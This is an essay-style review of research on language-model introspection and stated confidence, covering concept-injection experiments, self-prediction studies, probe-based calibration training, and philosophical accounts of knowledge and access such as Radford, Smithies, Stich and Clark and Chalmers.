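| GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Whether Llama changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

General ability can't explain the first two rows, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. A shortage of examples can't explain them either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no new examples of self-prediction, but GPT-4o's predictions of itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

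Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would work out its answer internally, then pick out its second letter. This would explain why the models could not predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they can't compute a whole story before writing the first word. They could also estimate confidence this way, by working out an answer and putting its probability into words, though a probable answer can still be wrong.

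The advantage may also be limited to simple properties. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Each model learned as much about the other as about itself. Similarly, in the third row of the table, models could learn to predict whether Llama would back down when challenged, but Llama had no advantage in predicting this.

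*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that in comparisons between models as different as Llama and GPT-4o, a model's answers may match its own behaviour best simply because it resembles itself more than the other model, even if it never consults its own states. The paper therefore compares models with very similar ones, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points.

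Their 21 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, judged pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences:

Δ = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model consults its own sentence probabilities when asked, its replies should track those probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

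One model's replies correlated about as well with the probabilities of nearly identical models as with its own, and the correlation was clearly weaker only for unrelated models. A second experiment, on which word best continues a text, gave the same result. The models judged grammar well both when asked directly and when scored by probability, and those with at least 70 billion weights did better when asked. So a model can answer questions about language accurately without reporting the probabilities it uses to generate text. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that token probabilities explain only a small part of the variation in confidence ratings.

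### Detecting an injected concept

The most direct test is to change a model's hidden states and ask it whether anything has changed. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. He got a direction for "bread" by recording the hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average hidden state for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the direction to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

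Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state. The dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from text it has already written doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just turn the state into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" might say "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the most likely way to end the sentence. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept.

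Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so the injections had not simply made it more agreeable. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

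Another of Lindsey's experiments examined whether a model can tell its own text from someone else's. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" direction into its hidden states before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier hidden states, not only on the visible text. Kadavath and colleagues had cautioned that models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from text written by others.

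### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. With an injection at the best layer, Qwen detected it in 54% of usable responses and Llama in 32%. But the share that named the right concept never exceeded 14% for Qwen or 13% for Llama.

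The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When wrong, the models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things.

Three further experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming it are separate processes. When the researchers set the model's earlier reply to the concept word, naming improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses also came earlier than right ones, about 12 words into the response. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, and that the continued injection then sometimes pushes them towards the right word.

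Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At a layer and strength where this did not happen, Qwen still answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to answer "yes" explains only part of the result.

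In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, some components in the model's later layers push it to answer "no". An injection activates components in earlier layers, and these suppress the later components, which allows the model to answer "yes". The model uses largely different components to name the concept.

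This signal often fails to reach the output. Lederman and Mahowald took trials in which the model denied an injection and converted its middle-layer states into token probabilities, as if they came from the final layer. The ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the last layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the same late drop and suggests that training may have taught models to deny unusual abilities, or that they default to "no" because the question is so unfamiliar.

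A general alarm could still help a model state its confidence, since the model can lower its rating without identifying what is wrong with the answer. But an injected direction is an artificial disturbance, and a wrong answer may not cause anything like it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence of a connection. In models trained to report simple signals that arise in their own processing, the components that detect anomalies also help make those reports.

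### Surface cues

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that models can pass many introspection tests without examining their states. Singh and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which a model saw sentences labelled according to its own hidden states and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Some labels came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral actions, so the model could do well just by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so that the probe's labels still depended on the model's hidden states but no longer on anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label.

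They found a similar problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which gave models false claims, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The models had to predict which of three categories described how strongly the fact they had learned held up against the false claim in their own processing. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier scored 50% and 57% using only the numbers that represent "France" and "Rome" before the model processes them. This doesn't prove that the models used such cues, but it means their success is not evidence of introspection.

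The injection experiments avoid this problem, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues added a condition to these experiments in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. They failed to tell the two manipulations apart even when they could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither.

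Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect irregularity in general, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results. They don't claim this rules out introspection, because a system could monitor its own state without knowing what had disturbed it. More fundamentally, they object that accurate reports can't establish introspection in the strong sense. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its hidden states grew unusually large would often be right, but it would not represent anything about its own states. The same objection applies to Binder and colleagues' results, because a model that simulates its answer has privileged access to it but may never represent it *as* its own answer.

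An account of confidence may not need a standard this strict. A confidence rating that reliably fell when the relevant hidden state changed would be useful whether or not the model represented that state as its own.

### Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence

In neurofeedback, people watch a display driven by their brain activity and learn to change that activity by trial and error. Ji-An and colleagues reported that language models can control their hidden states in a comparable way, but their models could raise a "moral" signal by writing, or planning to write, a kind sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this option by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe scored the model's hidden states from 0 to 100. The model was told to maximise the score but not what it measured. In some sessions the score rewarded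 a positive internal state, in others a negative one, and in a control condition it was random.

The study tested four models on sentiment, morality and truth. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a small but statistically significant difference in the right direction, and more than half of those 45 came from the sentiment sentences. On those sentences, the probe's output at the middle layer rose over the session in all three conditions, including the random one.

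Some of the significant results could have arisen without the models controlling their states. If the probe's output drifts upwards, a model rewarded for positive states is shown rising scores and a model rewarded for negative states is shown falling ones. Being shown good scores might also make a model's hidden states more positive. But the task was hard, because the models had to write the same sentence each time and could not reason in between, whereas a person in a neurofeedback study can try out different thoughts. The weak results therefore count against the earlier claim of control, but they are poor evidence that models can't read their own states.

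### Teaching a model to state its confidence

If models don't reliably report internal signals by default, training might teach them to. Cacioli (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, with a preregistered method and success criterion. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target for each question based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target.

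To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan left out every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong. The attempt failed because this filter removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Of the 1,107 questions that remained, 87% had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to say 95% every time. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, and the registered plan called for the project to stop.

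In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 when the targets were shuffled among the questions. The trained model nearly always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%. Its accuracy on trivia again fell to 50%. On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

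The target that Cacioli calls self-consistency is based on how many answers are correct, so it depends on the answer key. If a model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its answers would agree completely, but its target would be 5%. The training therefore taught the model which questions it tends to get right, not how much its samples agree.

CogAlign, introduced by Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *From Sampling to Cognition*, uses a target that adjusts the share of correct samples for how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model declines to answer. The adjustment is meant to distinguish a confused model from one that holds a persistent false belief. Li and colleagues report better calibration on six sets of factual questions, with no loss in the model's ability to answer them.

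Xi and colleagues trained models to state what a probe reads. They took responses from a reasoning model, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained a new model on the result. In the York example, the 85 became 66, while the answer and the reasoning around it stayed the same. They also trained models on other targets. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over three sets of questions that were not used in training:

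| Confidence the model learned to state | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The original stated confidence | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Share of samples that were right | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| The probe's score | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The original model was right on 73% of the training topic's questions but only 26% of these, so the trained model could not have reached such a low calibration error by repeating an average it had learned. However, most of the gain is in calibration, and ranking improved only modestly. On multiple-choice questions, the trained model remained confident when it gave the same wrong answer in every order of the options, and the probe had missed those errors too.

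The last two rows give the most informative comparison. The share of correct samples is a more accurate estimate of how often the model succeeds on a training question, but training on the probe's score worked better. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is because the probe's score depends only on information in the hidden state, which the new model can also compute. The share of correct samples includes variation that the hidden state doesn't contain, so the model can only memorise it question by question.

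### Revealing access or creating it

A trained model may give accurate confidence ratings without consulting the internal state that the ratings are supposed to describe. For example, it might learn to give low ratings on questions about obscure villages. *Interventional Training* calls this causal bypass and finds that ordinary training on correct self-reports can produce it. Causal bypass is less of a problem when training also alters the internal state and requires the report to change with it.

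Xi and colleagues' method allows such a bypass. The probe read the reasoning model's hidden states, but the model trained on the probe's scores started from the base version, so it never had to report the states that the probe read. It may have learned which questions are hard for models in general, especially since Ashuach and colleagues found only a small own-model advantage for probes. Binder and colleagues' comparison would help test this. If Ministral, trained on Qwen's probe scores, predicted Qwen's successes as well as Qwen did, there would be no reason to think that Qwen was consulting anything private.

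Even if a trained model consults its own state, training may have built a new mechanism for doing so or unblocked an existing one. The best evidence for an existing mechanism comes from testing whether models detect concepts injected into their hidden states. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that makes it refuse requests, without training it to introspect. At the strength they tested, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. In another experiment, they trained a single vector to add to the model's hidden states, which raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training. A single vector is unlikely to contain a new detection process, so it probably unblocked one the model already had.

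However, earlier training had created that process. Gemma's base version reported injections about as often when there was none as when there was one. In another model, the ability first appeared when developers trained it to prefer some responses to others, although those preferences were not specifically about introspection.

Binder and colleagues' models are harder to classify. The training examples can't have supplied all the information, because other models learned from the same examples and did worse. But the models could barely predict themselves before training, and 30,000 examples are enough to create a connection between a model's internal states and its answers, as well as to make an existing one usable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a similar pattern in models trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. They usually do better if they start as copies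 of that model, which suggests that much of what they need is present before training. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

The evidence that training unblocks an existing route is weaker for confidence. Xi and colleagues' probe used information the model already had, but a version of the model stated anything close to it only after training on 10,000 rewritten responses. If that training built the route rather than unblocking an existing one, the original Qwen3-14B could not have used this information when it put its confidence in York at 85.

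## Does unreported information count as access?

Suppose a model's stated confidence in a wrong answer is 95%, but a probe on its hidden states gives that answer only a 20% chance of being right. If the information behind the lower figure is part of the model's evidence, the stated confidence conflicts with that evidence and is unjustified. If it isn't, the model may be wrong but reasonable, like a juror who follows misleading evidence.

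Philosophers have argued for decades about people who have information they can't report. Comparing a language model to these people goes beyond what the philosophers wrote and assumes that a model can have something like beliefs and reasons.

### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, who is certain he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth died, he gives many right answers while feeling that he is guessing. His success surprises him, and he concludes that he knows some history. Radford thought it plausible that Jean knew the queen died in 1603 without believing it. David Armstrong objected that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge. Radford replied that perhaps it was clear, and that other philosophers had learned their theory from too few kinds of example.

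Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put a similar case to people on the University of Wisconsin campus. Kate has studied the date many times for an exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall it, and writes "1603" as a guess. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, compared with 37% of another 30 asked whether she believed it. The survey can't settle what knowledge is, and Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel claim only that verdicts like Radford's are not unusual.

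Like Jean, the models in the word-finding study seemed to have information that they could not report having. When given a first letter, they often produced words that they had failed to produce in 21 attempts, yet their reports did not distinguish the words they would recognise from the rest.

Radford's case supports the idea that a model can know a fact it doubts, but it gives much less support to the idea that a model knows its answer is wrong while asserting it. Jean's information affects his answer but not his confidence, so he is right but too doubtful. In the opening example, the model is overconfident in a wrong answer, and the correctness signal that would correct it affects neither its answer nor its confidence.

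The case also concerns knowledge rather than justification. Kate tries to remember the date and can't, so at that moment she can find no reason to prefer 1603 to 1613. An externalist can say that she knows the date anyway, because her studying produced the answer. An accessibilist can reply that her reasons are still in memory and that panic is keeping her from them. With ten quiet minutes, she might well remember reciting the date to a friend that morning. It is hard to say what the equivalent of those ten minutes would be for a model whose signal has only ever been extracted with a trained probe.

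### Information in a blind spot

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, which leaves them with a large blind spot. Many experience nothing when an object appears there. But if an experimenter shows them an X or an O there and makes them guess which it is, they often guess very reliably.

*Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* (Smithies, 2019) argues that this unconscious information does not justify any belief about what is in the blind spot. Patients tend to form no such belief until they learn that their guesses are reliable. That seems entirely reasonable, since the loss of sight has not impaired their reasoning. Smithies concludes that the information isn't evidence, because if it were, these patients would be failing to believe what their evidence supports, and so would be less than fully rational.

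He compares them to a hospital patient who wakes up with a device in her brain that registers objects behind her head. A doctor holds up some fingers there and asks how many. The patient guesses right, to her surprise, but until she learns about the device, she has no reason to think one number is more likely than another.

Smithies extends the verdict to an imaginary patient with "super-blindsight", who spontaneously forms true beliefs about the blind spot. Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, distinguishes actual blindsighted people from stipulated ones. The argument about real patients relies on their being reasonable to withhold belief. Because the imaginary patient does form beliefs, the case against him needs another premise. Smithies relies on his general argument for accessibilism, according to which beliefs such as "there is an X in my blind spot, but I have no justification to believe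 it" cannot be justified.

In the discussion that follows the essay, Eric Thomson gives the externalist's answer. Observers who know how the patient's brain tracks the world can see that his belief is justified, even if he can't. The patient should say something humbler, such as "there is an X, but I don't know whether I'm justified in believing it". Smithies replies that it is irrational to hold a belief while agnostic about whether it is justified. That seems too strict for everyday hunches. A mother who feels sure that her son is upset may have no view on whether the feeling is justified, and she isn't obviously irrational to keep it.

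A forced choice can bring out information that a model doesn't volunteer, just as it can with blindsight patients. P(True) does this when a model's stated confidence is uninformative. But Smithies's main argument does not apply to models, because it begins with people who sensibly withhold belief, whereas models tend to give their wrong answers with high confidence. The information in the model also counts against its answer, whereas in blindsight it supports the patient's guess.

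A closer human parallel is a driver who has a stop sign in her blind spot and confidently reports that the road is clear. If the sign never affected her experience, few people would call her confidence unreasonable, even if a brain scan showed that her visual system had registered the sign. This somewhat supports the accessibilist.

Smithies explains the difference between sight and blindsight by phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to see. In another essay, *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, he writes that the information in blindsight has no phenomenal character and so "falls outside the scope of introspection". He accepts that a creature with no consciousness could not have justified beliefs. If language models aren't conscious, his theory implies that nothing they say is justified, whether or not a hidden signal agrees with it. Their unreported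 information wouldn't count as access either, because they lack consciousness, regardless of any gap between a probe's reading and their stated confidence.

*Unconscious perceptual justification* (2018) concludes that unconscious perception can quite plausibly justify beliefs. It argues that if consciousness is a matter of what a state does in the mind, the best current theories of it don't seem to give conscious states any special power to justify beliefs, and that if consciousness is something more, it is mysterious why only conscious states should justify them. Separating what a model can report from what it can't, without first deciding whether the model is conscious, requires a test based on what the information does.

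### States that shape beliefs without being beliefs

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) offers most of a test for whether unreported information counts as access. Subdoxastic states are psychological states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. For example, English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, presumably because their minds store rules of grammar, but they can't state the rules. In an experiment by Bela Julesz, people looked at two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, they saw that section float in front of or behind the rest. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, but none of them could report it.

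Stich thinks such states differ from beliefs because people have no conscious access to them and because they are largely cut off from inference. Suppose your language system stores a rule r, and you come to believe that if r is correct, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believes both this and r will conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but you won't, even though your language system stores r. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief. The measurement of the dots, by contrast, leads only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other visual features.

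One of Stich's examples is relevant when a researcher asks a model about its own answer. Men in a study by Eckhard Hess saw two nearly identical photographs of a young woman and found her more attractive in the one where her pupils had been enlarged, but they couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich suggests the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name brings up a belief she already has.

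P(True) raises the same problem. If a model is asked whether its own answer is true and judges it to be wrong, the question may have uncovered an existing judgment or produced a new one. In Gemma 3 27B, an evaluation forms just after the answer and helps determine the later judgment, so the model has relevant information before it is asked. But this is compatible with Stich's account, in which a subdoxastic state can exist first and then give rise to a belief.

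How widely the model can use the evaluation matters more. So far, researchers have linked it to the model's confidence rating and its verdict on the answer, and have found that steering along confidence directions changes whether a model abstains. These uses all concern the answer itself, much as the dot measurements lead only to judgements of depth. A test modelled on the Chomsky example would look for wider use. A researcher could tell the model that the meeting is on Tuesday if its last answer was wrong and on Friday otherwise, then ask only for the day. If altering the stored evaluation changed the day the model gave, and many other conclusions like it, the evaluation would work much more like a belief.

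Smithies would not accept that as enough. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Smithies, 2019), which shares its title with Stich's paper, he argues that believing something means being disposed to judge it true when you consider the question. Suppose your representation of r disposes you to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but you are not disposed to judge that r is correct. Smithies thinks the inference would be irrational, so the representation can't be a belief, however freely it enters into inferences. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that other views take inferential integration to be sufficient for a state to justify a belief. On those views, the meeting test would be decisive.

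Gilbert Harman went much further in the other direction, arguing that perceivers use even retinal stimulation the way people use beliefs in inference, so there is some reason to call it a belief. Stich replies that Harman then can't say what the perceiver believes. A similar problem arises with probes. The researcher who trains a probe supplies the label "this answer is right", but the state the probe reads might instead indicate that the topic is familiar.

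Stich would consider calling a hidden state a belief if some mechanism were actively blocking access to it, as psychoanalysts suppose happens with repressed beliefs. This exception could support the view that models know more than they say. The experiments with injected concepts found something like this, since removing the direction behind a model's refusals greatly improved its ability to report an injection. Zhao and colleagues found components that push confidence ratings up, but it is not clear that these components hide any information about correctness.

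### Four conditions for a belief

Mentalists hold that a signal can be among the model's reasons if it is one of the model's mental states and bears on the answer, even if the model doesn't report it or reflect on it. The best argument for this view is that a person shouldn't become more justified just by failing to bring a doubt to mind. If you have learned that a friend exaggerates, that seems to weaken your reason to trust him even when you are thinking about something else.

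But the mentalist has to show that the signal is a mental state of the right kind. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for this, and they write about language models directly. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, which is no use with a system that can't be paid and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can see and edit every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to write. Each condition is a matter of degree. They did not apply the conditions to signals about a model's own answers, but the evidence on those signals allows a rough assessment:

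| Condition | What it requires | How correctness signals do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Often well, but poorly on errors that come from strong associations |
| Coherence | It respects logic and gives the same verdict when a sentence is reworded | Hardly tested |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding it works across subjects | Partly, mainly between similar tasks |
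| Use | The model uses it, as it would a belief, to decide what to write | Shown for a stored evaluation of the answer, but not for accuracy signals in general |

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a belief. Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified more than 80% of sentences about common facts correctly. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. A state that doesn't distinguish a claim from its denial is not a belief about the claim. Coherence isn't enough either, because many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, are just as coherent as truth.

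Correctness signals would be easy to test for coherence. Only one city was the first in the UK to become a European City of Culture, so a signal in favour of York should count against Glasgow, and its probabilities for all the cities should not add up to more than 1. It should also give the same score to two ways of writing the same answer. In the Volvo bus example, Gekhman and colleagues' probe scored "Volvo Buses" far above "Volvo", although both counted as correct. This is only one example, but it shows that a probe can rank answers perfectly even when its scores don't make sense as degrees of belief.

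On uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false sentences about cities changed when the sentences were negated. Correctness probes have a similar problem, since they seem to rely on different signals for different skills. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity condition is partly practical, because a state that researchers can't find on new topics is of little use to them, even if the model can use it. A mentalist could reasonably give uniformity less weight, because what justifies someone's belief should not depend on how easily other people can tell what she is thinking.

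The condition about use is the most demanding. In one of their illustrations, a model must recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher pushes its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, the state was functioning as a belief. Changing a confidence rating is a much narrower effect. Still, a belief can fail to guide behaviour on a particular occasion. In another of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's stories, Ben has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but he gets absorbed in his music and drives towards it anyway. Two thirds of the people asked said he knew it was closed. A single confident mistake therefore doesn't show that a model lacked the belief that would have corrected it.

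The mentalist's main difficulty is that different signals meet different conditions. Some probes predict correctness well, but researchers have not shown that the model uses the information those probes detect. Gemma's stored evaluation affects what the model writes, but it mainly predicts the model's own verdict on its answer. When a model is confidently wrong, that verdict is usually that the answer is right. If the evaluation is the model's belief about its answer, in most of these cases the model has no contrary belief to report.

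A signal that meets the four conditions may still not be a justified belief. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, but chose accuracy, mainly because it is easier to test and does more to explain the model's success. An internalist can't substitute accuracy for reasonableness because, as Smithies points out, only justified beliefs can justify others. A mentalist who shows that the signal is a belief must therefore also show that it is justified, or else that it works like a perceptual experience, which can justify beliefs without needing justification.

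### What the model could find by reflecting

A strict accessibilist says the unreported signal doesn't count, because researchers find it by training a probe rather than the model finding it by reflection. The strongest argument for this view is that justification should depend on what a thinker could reasonably do with what is available to her. If a careful search of everything available to the model turned up no reason for doubt, lowering its confidence would have been arbitrary, even though it would have been an improvement.

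Under Smithies's idealised account of reflection, a person can have justification that she is too tired or too dense to use. But in *Why Justification Matters*, ideal reflection means reasoning perfectly about the information you already have, not acquiring more. A perfect reasoner in the model's position could therefore use the signal only if it already belonged to the model's information in the relevant sense, which is the point in dispute.

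The verdict doesn't show that the model's 95% confidence is justified either, since that confidence needs its own support. If the model could find nothing by reflecting that supports such a high figure, a strict accessibilist will call the confidence unjustified. The hidden signal the probe detects is then irrelevant to that judgment, much as Norman's unjustified belief would stay unjustified if an unread letter in his pocket contradicted it.

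Most accessibilists require only that a thinker could reach her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows this to take long and difficult reflection, provided that reflection alone is enough. Applied to models, this view depends on which ways of drawing out information count as the model's own reflection. Some of the candidates add information or change the model:

| What a researcher does | What it adds |
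|---|---|
| Asks the model whether its answer is right | Nothing about the subject |
| Lets it reason at length first | Nothing about the subject |
| Shows it ten of its own earlier answers | Information about its behaviour |
| Shows it worked examples with marks | Information about what a good judgement looks like |
| Gives it the first letter of the answer | Information about the answer |
| Trains it to state a probe's scores | Information from marked answers, and new weights |

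The first two are the best candidates, since they only direct the model to material it already has. Showing it ten earlier answers is more like giving Jean a transcript of his guesses than asking him to reflect, and anyone else could learn as much from those answers. The first letter is new evidence, like the view outside the train. Training changes the model itself. A woman who takes a wine-tasting course may learn to tell a Burgundy from a Rioja, but this doesn't show that she could have told them apart by reflecting beforehand, even if her tongue always responded differently to them.

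On this view, a model has access to a doubt if it would judge its answer to be wrong when asked a neutral question, even if it had just stated 95% confidence in that answer. It doesn't have access to a doubt that only a probe can find. Some cases fall in between, such as a model with a P(True) of 0.55, which will usually write "True" even though its probability shows some doubt. The written judgement seems the better guide to access here, because a person who reflects on an answer reaches a verdict without learning how close she came to the opposite one.

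Gibbons's version of accessibilism, which allows any short route of access, could give a different result. If a developer gave a model a tool that returned the probe's score on request, a low score would count against the model's answer even if the model never used the tool, just as the note on the refrigerator counts against the belief about cream cheese.

### An externalist's answer

An externalist would say the search for access was unnecessary. A reliabilist asks how often the process that produced the 95% gets things right. If only 60% of the answers to which the model gives 95% are right, its confidence is poorly founded, whether or not a better signal exists inside the model. An advantage of this view is that researchers can measure everything it depends on. It also explains why people are inclined to credit Kate with knowledge, and it allows animals and small children to have justified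 beliefs even if they can't reflect on them.

But a reliabilist faces a question similar to the one about access when considering what the model *should* have believed. Alvin Goldman's 1979 definition, which *Why Justification Matters* quotes, says that a person is justified in forming a belief if some reliable way of forming it is "available" to her and would lead her to it from her present state. So the reliabilist must also decide whether the model had a process available that would have used the hidden signal to lower its confidence. The steering experiments show that researchers can build such a process, but not that the model had one.

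### Loose and strict access

Accessibilists already have to count reasons that a person isn't thinking about, because people have stored beliefs. They usually say that a person has access to whatever the right prompt would bring to mind. That answer is harder to accept for language models. With a hint, a model can produce a word it had repeatedly failed to name, and with enough steering it can state almost any confidence a researcher chooses. If every such disposition counts, a model has access even to signals that seem to be just part of its machinery.

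A stricter requirement might be that a person must be able to identify the information behind a belief and see why it supports the belief. This would exclude an unread correctness signal, but also Nour's cues, the stored rules behind a speaker's sense of grammar, and much of what lets an expert recognise a bird at a glance. Some of these people can instead rely on their record of being right, but a child who knows that a sentence sounds wrong has no such record in mind.

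Smithies's account of belief suggests a position between the two. Memories count because a person is disposed to judge them true when she considers the matter, which is not the case for grammatical rules or the measurement of the dots. Without his requirement that the judgement be conscious, a model would have access to a doubt about its answer if it would express that doubt when asked whether the answer was right. This standard would include many stored beliefs and exclude signals that only a probe detects. It would also exclude the expert's cues, but her resulting belief about the bird could still rest on how the bird looks to her and what she remembers about its kind.

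This compromise has a weakness, which is that a model may have no settled disposition. A person who remembers her mother's maiden name will give it however you word the question. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, however, seemed confident or doubtful depending on how the researchers asked. A doubt that appears under only some wordings is only weakly the model's own judgement. The compromise therefore works best if it also requires the doubt to persist across ordinary changes of wording, though some cases will still be borderline.

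William Alston suspected that disputes of this sort are partly about words. Norman's belief has one good quality, since it comes from a reliable source, and lacks another, since he has no reason to trust that source. Once both facts are clear, it may matter less which quality we call "justification". *Why Justification Matters* agrees about the method but maintains that a real disagreement remains over which qualities are important. We can likewise say that a model's hidden states contain a reliable sign of error and that the model can't find that sign by reflecting. A user who wants to avoid errors will care mostly that the sign exists, while someone deciding whether the model's answer was reasonable will care more that the model couldn't find it.

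### A model with a probe attached

If the model lacks the information, perhaps the model and probe together have it. Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto's notebook offers a way to test this. They hold that anything that plays the role of a belief is a belief, wherever it is. Smithies lists the conditions they set for the notebook: Otto relies on it constantly, can get at its contents easily, automatically accepts what he reads, and consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down.

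A probe that researchers run once, months after the model gave its answer, fails all four conditions. If a developer built the probe into a product, so that the score appeared with every answer and the model always adjusted its confidence to match, the probe would meet the first three. It would still fail the fourth, because the model never accepted the information earlier, but Smithies doubts that condition because people can believe things they have never consciously endorsed.

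Clark and Chalmers's view supports a fair case that the model and probe together have the information. But the combined system would be a different subject from the original model, or at least the same subject with new abilities. Otto doesn't know where the museum is without his notebook, even if he does with it. The probe also contributes more than the notebook does, because Otto wrote down what he had learned himself, while the probe's weights come from answers that other people marked. Even if the combined system knows that an answer is doubtful, that doesn't show that the model already knew.

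Smithies would deny that the combined system has a new belief if the score reaches the model as text, because reading a score is more like perception than introspection. If someone altered the score before it reached the prompt, the model could be perfectly rational and still misjudge its answer. Feeding the score directly into the hidden states would remove the reading step, but would not by itself enable the model to reflect on the result.

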